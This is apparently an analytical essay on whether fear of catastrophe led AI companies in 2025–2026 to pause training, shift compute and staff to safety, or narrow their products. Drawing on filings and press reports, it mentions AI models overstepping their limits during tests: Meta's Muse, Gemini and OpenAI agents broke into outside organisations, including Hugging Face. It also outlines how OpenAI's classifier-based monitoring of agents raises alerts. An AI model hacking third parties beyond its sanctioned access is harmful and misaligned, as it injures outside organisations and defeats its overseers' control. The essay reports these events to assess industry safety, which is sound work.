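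The longer estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, but Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier. A company could make a string of small upgrades without ever saying that any of them advanced the frontier. The rule may also overlap with checks that Anthropic would do anyway. If clearing a model for internal use already takes five days, the rule adds only nine more.

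### What Amodei asks for, and what he refuses

In the first of his two essays on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei gave one reason for slowing down besides the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

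Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, and six weeks is 6 to 12 percent of that time.

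He said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He also hoped that if companies slowed down together, none would have to sacrifice its commercial advantage. Slowing down on these terms is very different from a company giving up the race out of fear.

The second essay proposed a law based on the plan. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. The government could block training as well as sales. If a model crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, developers could not release it or continue training it.

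But Amodei again rejected a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

The first reason is a weaker argument against a short pause than it sounds. Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If they all stopped for three months, they would probably still be ahead. The reason is a much better argument against a pause of several years. It is also a much better argument against one company stopping alone, since another American company would soon take the lead.

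Lifland's group also accepts that the American lead is short, but it would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. It thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which requires an international agreement. The group would resume research only if negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

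Thezvi asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. In January Amodei said he would prefer everyone to pause, so calling a pause "undesirable" in November sounds like a change of mind. He may have meant only a pause that others didn't join, but two of his three reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence that it can be safe, would also apply to a universal pause.

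American companies would also take a legal risk by slowing down together. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. Such an agreement could break the laws that stop competitors from conspiring to restrict a market. The plaintiffs relied on public remarks, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from those laws and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The lawsuit doesn't prove that the companies had an agreement, but it gives every company a reason to decide on any pause independently, or at least to describe the decision as its own.

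### Google and Meta

Other companies had similar accidents. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by an outside firm, after a "misconfiguration" gave it internet access. In September Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. According to KTVU, Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two.

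Google and Anthropic each had a model break into three organisations during tests of its hacking ability. Anthropic paused some of its training. On 2 September, when Nolan counted Anthropic as the second leading company to reveal a pause, neither Google nor Meta had announced one. This is some evidence that individual companies chose to pause, rather than being forced to by a new rule or an industry-wide shortage. However, a shortage could still have hit Anthropic harder than Google, which designs its own chips.

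But Google did not disclose the hacks until the Wall Street Journal asked about them, four months after they happened. If Google had paused training, it might not have disclosed that either.

Google did not appear to be slowing down in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on the less reliable site Freedom Bunker, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google immediately uses its best models to build the next ones while Anthropic's rule makes it wait 14 days each time, Anthropic will lose ground with every generation.

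### Looking for the pauses in the trend

If the pauses slowed AI much, measurements of what models can do should eventually show it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* and an earlier analysis report that the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch has put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the scores show no sign of a slowdown.

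A visible slowdown in the index would be surprising. The best score changes only when somebody produces a stronger model, and Astra came out before OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's November delay, so only the summer pauses could have affected it. If those pauses delayed Astra by two weeks, the index would have risen at 16.4 points a year without them, instead of 15.8. That difference is too small to detect, since Epoch has published two scores for one older model, OpenAI's o1, that are 0.4 points apart. At the same pace, even a six-week delay amounts to less than two points.

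METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and looked at internal figures, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR based its estimate mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure depends a good deal on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers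 gave 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

Unreleased models may explain some of the disagreement with Epoch. Thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped with Mythos but otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks that argument fails once internal models are included.

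Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. This seems to weaken the claim, but the doubled pace does not prove that the August pause had no effect. A company that worked at 1.9 times its old pace but stopped completely for six weeks of the year would still average about 1.7 times its old pace, which is well inside METR's interval. METR left before November, so its report provides no evidence about the pretraining delay.

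METR guesses that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from using AI in research, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. People assisted by AI still do most of that research. If METR is right, postponing one large training run leaves the main cause of the acceleration in place, because the researchers still have their AI assistants. The 14-day rule restricts only the newest assistant, for two weeks.

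Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap". A company would have good reason to keep such methods secret whether it feared a race or wanted to win one.

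### A start date that nobody saw

People outside Anthropic have no way to confirm that it delayed anything. Tech Trenches points out that nobody else saw the November date or will see pretraining begin. The 14-day rule is also hard to verify, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches could find no commitment to have anyone check the 14 days or to publish a log of how staff used the model. Amodei wrote in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

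One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might be presenting an ordinary gap in its schedule as a delay. The company might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the next several weeks on their later training, as it would have done anyway.

The best evidence for Anthropic's account is its stock-market filing. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic said in its S-1 of 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic disclosed the delay before the planned start in November, so it did not invent the story afterwards to explain a late run. Investors could also sue if the statement was false. Even Tech Trenches believes that "something was moved".

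The filing can't show that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November. A training run can slip because chips arrive late or an experiment fails, and the company could then use the extra weeks to improve security and call the whole delay a safety decision. Both statements may be true, but the filing mentions only theft, while the essay also attributes part of the delay to concerns about alignment, or how the model itself might behave.

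Other commenters thought a fake pause would be too risky. If Anthropic secretly broke such a public promise, an employee would probably say so, and the company would lose a lot of trust for a small gain. The company is also moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, and they would probably notice if the next model's training had already begun.

Even if Anthropic is telling the truth, its secrecy gives rivals less reason to match its restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep to a slower pace because each can see what the other is doing and respond. OpenAI and Google cannot see whether Anthropic has started a training run. They would have more reason to hold back if someone they trusted, such as one of the evaluators now working inside Anthropic, confirmed the date.

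## Where have money, computing power and staff gone?

Anthropic's stock-market filing, public since October 2026, shows roughly how much the company spends on research and how much on customers. It contains the company's first audited annual accounts, for 2025, and unaudited figures for 2026. If fear of catastrophe had moved money from stronger models to customers, research's share of the computing bill should have shrunk.

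### OpenAI before the scares of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, so research and development took nearly three-quarters of the total. Epoch worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September, which put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion. Epoch doubled the research figure because OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years in its accounts, which Epoch assumed meant two. The inference total probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so customers probably used more computing than the estimate implies.

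Of that $5 billion, Epoch AI found, only about $500 million paid for final runs, meaning those that turned out a model OpenAI went on to release, such as GPT-4.5. Experiments, basic research, making training data and similar work took up the remainder. Based on these figures, cancelling every final run would have freed about 7 percent of the year's computing. The share would have been much higher while a big run was under way, but a company that stops one still has to pay for most of its research.

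The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives the main figures as $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power. These figures don't separate the cost of research from the cost of serving customers.

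Epoch AI put OpenAI's research computing for 2025 at a projected $9 billion, and later wrote that the $50 billion OpenAI had committed to computing for 2026 was roughly three times its 2025 budget. These figures imply, as a rough guess, that research took a little over half of the 2025 budget, down from nearly three-quarters. The two figures may count different costs, so the drop could be smaller, or there may have been none. Any real drop came before the alarming test results and break-ins of 2026, and the growth of ChatGPT would explain it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a split for 2026.

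### Anthropic's research share went up

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, about $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, or 55 cents for each dollar. The breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* suggests that the company has not turned from research to sales, even though its computing spending fell relative to revenue.

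| Use of computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic's computing bill for the half-year was $6.6 billion higher than a year earlier. On these estimates, about 71 percent of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and 21 percent to serving paying customers. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2025, made before the filing, falls in between. It put research at $4.1 billion and inference at $2.7 billion, a research share of 60 percent, though its total was half a billion dollars too low.

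Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a larger figure of $9.7 billion for the cost of computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. That is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for the period, so it is probably the whole research budget, including salaries.

The 66 percent includes safety research and the computing that Anthropic's staff use when they work with Claude, as well as the training of stronger models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish what it spends on safety, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. So safety work could have grown a great deal within that total without anyone outside noticing.

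Even so, the figures are some evidence against the claim. In the Calder example, a frightened board moved chips to serving customers only if there was demand for them, and Anthropic had that demand. The company told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available computing. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue on average. Anthropic could have used its research chips very profitably to serve customers, but it kept about two-thirds of its computing for research and internal work.

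The table ends with the first half of 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and before Anthropic paused any training, so it can't show how the company reacted to either. It does cover the months when Anthropic was holding back Mythos.

The share of computing used for research is also a poor way to rank companies by their fear of catastrophe. Epoch's figures for two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026 imply that research took 79 percent of computing at MiniMax and 95 percent at Z.ai during parts of 2025. Their revenue in those periods was only $53 million and $27 million, respectively. With so few customers to serve, they would have had a high research share whatever they thought about catastrophe.

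### Paying for chips in advance

A company that rents chips by the hour saves money when it pauses a training run, but Anthropic mostly reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares the company to an airline that leases aircraft and starts paying when they arrive, whether or not it can fill the seats. Under its contracts with Google and Amazon, Anthropic owes minimum payments regardless of use. It can leave early only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement and fails to fix the breach.

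The deal with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, is more flexible. Either side could end the original agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). But the notice period is longer than any pause so far. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic also cannot use that right until initial periods end in January and March 2027, by which time the deal may cost about $3.1 billion a month.

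Press reports in the autumn of 2026 gave very different totals for these commitments. Fortune published two on the same day. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one in its headline, and Kahn's article gives a figure of as much as $750 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* adds a Reuters figure from an earlier confidential draft, and thezvi quotes another from the Wall Street Journal. The final row below comes from Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

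| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters | Spending over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or owed regardless of use |
| As much as $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All the deals named in the first filing, including upper limits and estimates |
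| $895.4 billion | Amended filing | Purchase commitments and leases, some of them running to 2045 |

The last two totals differ by more than they seem to, because the Tom's Hardware total includes two deals without fixed prices: an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for further Google chips and at least $20 billion for AMD chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says that the $895 billion leaves both out. Without them, the Tom's Hardware total falls to $637 billion, about $258 billion less than the amended filing. A larger Google contract accounts for $7 billion of the gap. The rest presumably comes from deals that the first filing mentioned without describing, and from contracts signed since. Adding the two unpriced deals to the $895 billion brings Anthropic's plans to a little over $1 trillion.

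About half of the $895 billion falls due before 2031 and nearly all of the rest between then and 2045, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the year from 30 September 2026, or $191 million a day, compared with third-quarter revenue of $184 million a day.

If a delayed training run left a tenth of that capacity idle for six weeks, Anthropic would pay about $800 million for unused chips. It could afford to, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But it would have no financial reason to leave the chips idle, because the bill is the same whether they sit unused, serve customers or run safety experiments. So a company with a contract like this can still pause a training run, but it will very likely use the chips for something else.

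Anthropic's contracts also give some indication of how fast it expects to grow. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June. By late October it had signed about $245 billion in new minimums, including leases. In the same four months it paused some of its RL training, and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Some of the chips covered by these contracts will serve customers, and most will arrive in later years, when Anthropic could decide to train more slowly. But any effect of fear on its long-term computing plans was too small to stop an enormous expansion.

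### Chips freed by the pauses

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said that it gave paying customers the chips freed by any of its pauses.

OpenAI kept at least some of its computing power in research, since it continued smaller training runs while the largest one was on hold. The company did not say how many chips the smaller runs used or what happened to the rest.

Anthropic could have moved chips from research to customers without much trouble. It told investors that it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It also had a strong motive, because each chip it moved would have reduced the amount of computing it had to buy. In the third quarter, when it paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, customers wanted more computing than it had. To meet the demand, it spent $5 billion, about half of its $9.86 billion computing bill for the quarter,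 on short-term capacity priced well above its long-term contracts.

Anthropic may well have moved some research chips to serving customers, but the size of its $5 billion purchase of short-term computing suggests that it protected most of its research. A company that wanted to slow down could have moved more of those chips and saved a good part of that money. Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million shortly before it listed its shares. Strauss and O'Reilly attribute the swing mainly to the short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

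The next accounts will be a better test, because Anthropic's pretraining delay runs from November into January. If the chips reserved for that run went to serving customers, serving should make up a larger share of the computing bill in the fourth quarter. A larger share could also mean that customers were buying more. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report how many tokens they process for customers, and how much of their contracted capacity has arrived and is in use. Monthly figures would at least let outsiders see whether service to customers jumped while training was stopped.

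### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the following four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to computing power OpenAI had already secured. If a company's capacity triples every year, chips that made up 20 percent of the total in 2023 make up less than 7 percent a year later and about 2 percent the year after. OpenAI also left it unclear whether the team would get an equal amount each year or most of it near the end.

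Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it, moving the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

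OpenAI still had three years to deliver the computing power it had promised for alignment research, but it had closed the team that was supposed to use it, and it did not publish how much alignment researchers received afterwards. In 2023 one of OpenAI's founders was worried enough about catastrophe to spend his time on the problem, yet alignment researchers still lost out to products and other research when people inside the company competed for chips.

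### The cost of watching agents

OpenAI's monitoring system has more plausibly changed how the company uses its chips. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which review the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If an alert suggests that an agent has broken an important security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

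The system covers all RL training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol models. OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's tool use after the company's August warning about that model.

OpenAI estimates that monitored inference needs 20 percent more computing power. If a job consists entirely of such inference, work that used to take 100 chips now takes 120. A fixed number of chips therefore does about 17 percent less work, which over a year is equivalent to a two-month pause. If monitored inference makes up only half of the job and the rest is updating the model, the loss is about 9 percent, or roughly a month. These are upper limits in practice, because OpenAI can buy more chips. But permanently monitoring every run could slow training more than the two-week halt that made the news.

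The dollar cost depends on how much inference OpenAI monitors, which it has not published. If a tenth of the $50 billion it planned to spend on computing in 2026 went to monitored inference, monitoring would cost about $1 billion a year.

OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons for the monitoring, as it did for the two-week halt. Whatever its motives, it used the computing power for security rather than to earn revenue, though security may bring in revenue indirectly if customers prefer a company whose agents don't attack people.

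### Engineers who changed jobs

Anthropic moved staff as well as chips. Mathur reports that it first moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The move announced on 30 November covers more than 100 further employees, including some of its senior technical leaders. Anthropic has also reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

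Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The 100 are about 2 percent of that total. If the three groups don't overlap, they come to around 300 people, or between 5 and 6 percent. Headcount had grown by about 170 percent in a year, a rate that adds 100 people every eleven days.

That comparison understates the moves, because a new recruit can't do the job of someone who has led pretraining for years. If the people who left the RL and pretraining teams were among the best there, the next model could be noticeably worse. But Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September. The engineers who stayed can get more done with Claude's help, so moving staff probably slows research less than it would have a few years ago.

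The staff moves are the clearest sign that fear changed how a leading company uses its resources. The first group came partly from the teams that make models stronger, as the claim would lead you to expect, but also from the inference team, which keeps Claude running for customers. The product engineers left work that brings in revenue even more directly. The motive for moving the product engineers is less certain, because customers want a service that stays up and protects their data, and a company about to list its shares would want that too. The work on alignment is harder to explain commercially.

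So the documented transfers of staff and of computing power for monitoring went to safety and security. Neither company has said that fear also led it to move resources to customers.

### Why revenue grew

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes businesses' demand for Claude to write software and do office work. In twelve months the number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more annually rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000. Existing customers also bought far more. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares their spending with what they spent before, was about 900 percent by the end of September.

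To support this growth, Anthropic spent only 2.3 times as much on computing to serve customers as it had a year earlier, because each dollar of that spending brought in about six times as much revenue. The company says its revenue rose relative to its overall computing costs because demand grew on capacity it had bought long before. More efficient models probably helped too. Anthropic did not have to take chips away from research to make these sales.

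Anthropic also has to keep revenue growing to pay for the contracts it has signed. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything, while revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

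A company with no fear of catastrophe would have faced the same demand and the same bills. Fear may have made Anthropic slightly keener to sell the models it already had, but the accounts can be explained without it. OpenAI, which spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025, was under at least as much pressure to sell.

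## Did companies narrow their products because of safety?

Several AI companies have narrowed their focus since 2025, and most accounts of why mention safety. The concern is usually with ordinary product harms, such as addictive chatbots, fake videos of real people or bots that mistreat children. These harms can be terrible for the people involved, but they differ from the mass harm that safety frameworks describe.

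### From research to products in 2025

In May 2025 CNBC reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI were putting products ahead of research. The report, republished by NBC Los Angeles, drew on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals, including former employees and people who asked not to be named. A move from research to products seems to fit the claim.

But these people said safety checks were shrinking too. Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 but took weeks to publish its model card, which describes how a model works and what dangers it might pose. A month before the release, Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, had urged AI staff to work faster and complained about "nanny products". That April, OpenAI launched a model even though some expert testers thought it behaved oddly. It later admitted that this had been "the wrong call". If fear had driven these companies toward products,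 they would presumably have tested them more carefully.

The shift did not slow scaling either. At Meta, the research that lost resources was mostly exploratory work by a unit called FAIR, which had studied, for example, how AI could improve drug therapies. Former employees said FAIR lost staff and computing power to the group that built Llama, Meta's family of general language models. Meta replied that its commitment to FAIR "remains strong". *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in June, a month after CNBC's story, Meta renamed its AI operation Meta Superintelligence Labs.

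Competition explains the shift well. Former Meta employees said that ChatGPT caught the company off guard in 2022, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek did so again in January 2025. Google did not give up frontier AI to focus on products either. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, said that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Business Standard, November 2026).

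### Character.AI gives up on general AI

Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, went much further. Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021 to bring "personalized superintelligence" to everyone. In 2025 its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Wired that the company had given up on that goal. Futurism reported that it was relying more and more on open models from companies such as DeepSeek and Meta, and concentrating on entertainment, mainly role-play with invented characters.

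This was narrower in that it covered a single field, and the company largely stopped scaling its own models. The change would be strong evidence for the claim if fear of catastrophe had caused it.

Character.AI had safety problems. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had emotionally and sexually abused her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself. Anand said that safety had become the top priority. But the lawsuit was about the role-play chatbots, and the company kept those while giving up the general AI. Even a company worried only about ordinary product harm would have had reason to do the opposite.

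Money is a better explanation for why Character.AI stopped building its own models. Training language models is extremely expensive, and the company had always struggled to earn revenue. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire the founders, and Futurism dates the change to that deal. Character.AI switched to other companies' models, but Forristal reports in *The AI graveyard* that it still filed for bankruptcy in 2026.

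One developer stopped building general models, but the two researchers who had wanted to build superintelligence went back to Google, which had far more computing power to pursue it.

### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic concentrated on programming and business customers while other companies launched apps for the public. In June 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Dario Amodei whether this had been "a values decision or a business decision". He answered that a company whose business model conflicts with its values will either betray those values or become irrelevant, so it should choose a business model that fits them (transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

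He thought consumer products rewarded companies for keeping people's attention, even to the point of addiction, and mentioned the "slop" produced by AI video models. He said businesses wanted useful things, such as new medicines and cheaper energy, and cared about long-term trust. He said this suited Anthropic's goal of deploying its models safely, but none of the consumer harms he named was catastrophic.

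A company's business model is indirectly connected to catastrophe. Amodei said Anthropic still had to make hard choices between its business and its values, but far fewer than it would have with another business model. A company that earns money by being reliable may find it easier to delay an unreliable model than a company that needs people to spend more time in its app every month.

But the choice has also made Anthropic a lot of money, so fear isn't needed to explain it. Amodei described the decision after it had succeeded, when it was easy to present as principled. And OpenAI turned to the same customers in 2026 for openly commercial reasons.

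Anthropic has fewer product lines, but it still offers Claude to the public, and its models are as general as any other company's. When Chang asked whether a company could keep a lasting lead in AI, Amodei replied that "model quality is the most important thing" and said Anthropic had been planning for its computing power to grow tenfold a year. A year earlier he had argued that business customers gave Anthropic a better incentive to improve its models.

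### OpenAI drops its "side quests"

In March 2026 Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, warned staff against missing their chance because they were "distracted by side quests". Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that she called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call". She wanted OpenAI to concentrate on productivity, particularly for businesses. She also said that having so many projects was slowing the company down, according to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*.

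| Product | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shopping in ChatGPT | OpenAI dropped plans to handle purchases and kept product browsing |
| Sora, a video app | OpenAI announced its closure on 24 March |
| Video in ChatGPT | OpenAI said it would not support it |
| Erotic version of ChatGPT | OpenAI reportedly paused its plans |
| Atlas, a web browser | OpenAI closed it on 9 August and moved its most useful features into ChatGPT |

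According to Peers in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, the retreat from shopping began a couple of weeks before news of Simo's speech got out. The report about the erotic chatbot comes from TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*.

Sora was the biggest cut, and OpenAI had plenty of ordinary business reasons to make it. OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45 percent by January, four months after the launch. Closing the app also ended a deal in which Disney was to invest $1 billion, about 2 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026.

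Product harm probably contributed. AP (2026) reported that Sora had raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere, and that users had made unauthorised videos of public figures. OpenAI also faced lawsuits from families who said that relatives had harmed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) points out that closing Sora removed a category of copyright and safety problems before a possible stock-market listing. This explains why a company that has to cut something might choose a video app, but it has little to do with mass harm.

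OpenAI cut its list of products partly to build more capable AI sooner. In April Altman said that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing power and product work on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies", according to Business Today (2026). In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that text models were "going to go to AGI" and that he expected much better ones that year. Sora's researchers moved to simulating the physical world for robotics.

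On the day it told staff that Sora was closing, OpenAI moved oversight of safety from Altman to Mark Chen, its chief research officer, and oversight of security to Brockman. The changes were meant to give Altman more time to raise money and secure data centres. A company that cuts products out of fear of catastrophe would be unlikely to free its chief executive from safety work so that he could find more computing power, though Chen may have been just as careful as Altman.

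Coding agents would also have been a strange product to keep if OpenAI had chosen its products mainly to avoid catastrophe. A fake video can ruin someone's reputation, but a model that is good at writing software can help people break into computers and speed up the development of stronger models. Less than four months after OpenAI decided to concentrate on coding and business users, its agents attacked Hugging Face, though there is no evidence that the change of focus caused the attack.

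Competition explains the cuts even if fear of catastrophe played no part. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, while OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

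Among these companies, only Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, explicitly connected fear with narrower systems. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer about how to control AI designed to keep getting smarter than people. He proposed instead a series of systems that would each tend to focus on one field, such as medicine, with real limits on their autonomy. He argued that these would pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges".

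His plan was never completely narrow. One of his three examples was an AI companion that would work across more than one field, helping everyone learn, get things done and feel supported.

Suleyman also published his essay just as Microsoft became free to build larger models. Its contract with OpenAI had barred it from developing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. After a new agreement removed those limits, Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted his team to develop "the absolute frontier" and that "we should accelerate", as long as they avoided harm. The old contract had restricted Microsoft's scaling more firmly than anything in his essay did.

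In June 2026 Microsoft announced seven models of its own. They included separate models for coding, images, voice and transcription, but also a general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) expected the computing power used to train frontier models to grow a thousandfold in three years, and promised "a rapid scale-up in our compute and capabilities" at Microsoft.

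The closest match to Suleyman's 2025 plan was a model for clinical work that Microsoft was building with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system. The clinic would own the model and use it first. Even this model had commercial appeal, because Suleyman expected it to do things in healthcare that general systems could not match.

That October, Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had a better pretrained model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* relays the claim from Business Insider. The claim rests on Microsoft's internal tests, so outsiders can't check it. But a company limiting itself to separate fields out of caution would have little reason to boast about its general model.

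By November the main argument for specialised models was their lower cost. Suleyman told Reuters that building technology for different fields was helping Microsoft keep costs low (*Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic*, The Korea Times, 2026). He also said the attack on Hugging Face had made him focus on safeguards as well as performance, and he called alignment and preventing harmful actions his top priority. Microsoft was also offering its new cybersecurity model only to a limited group of customers.

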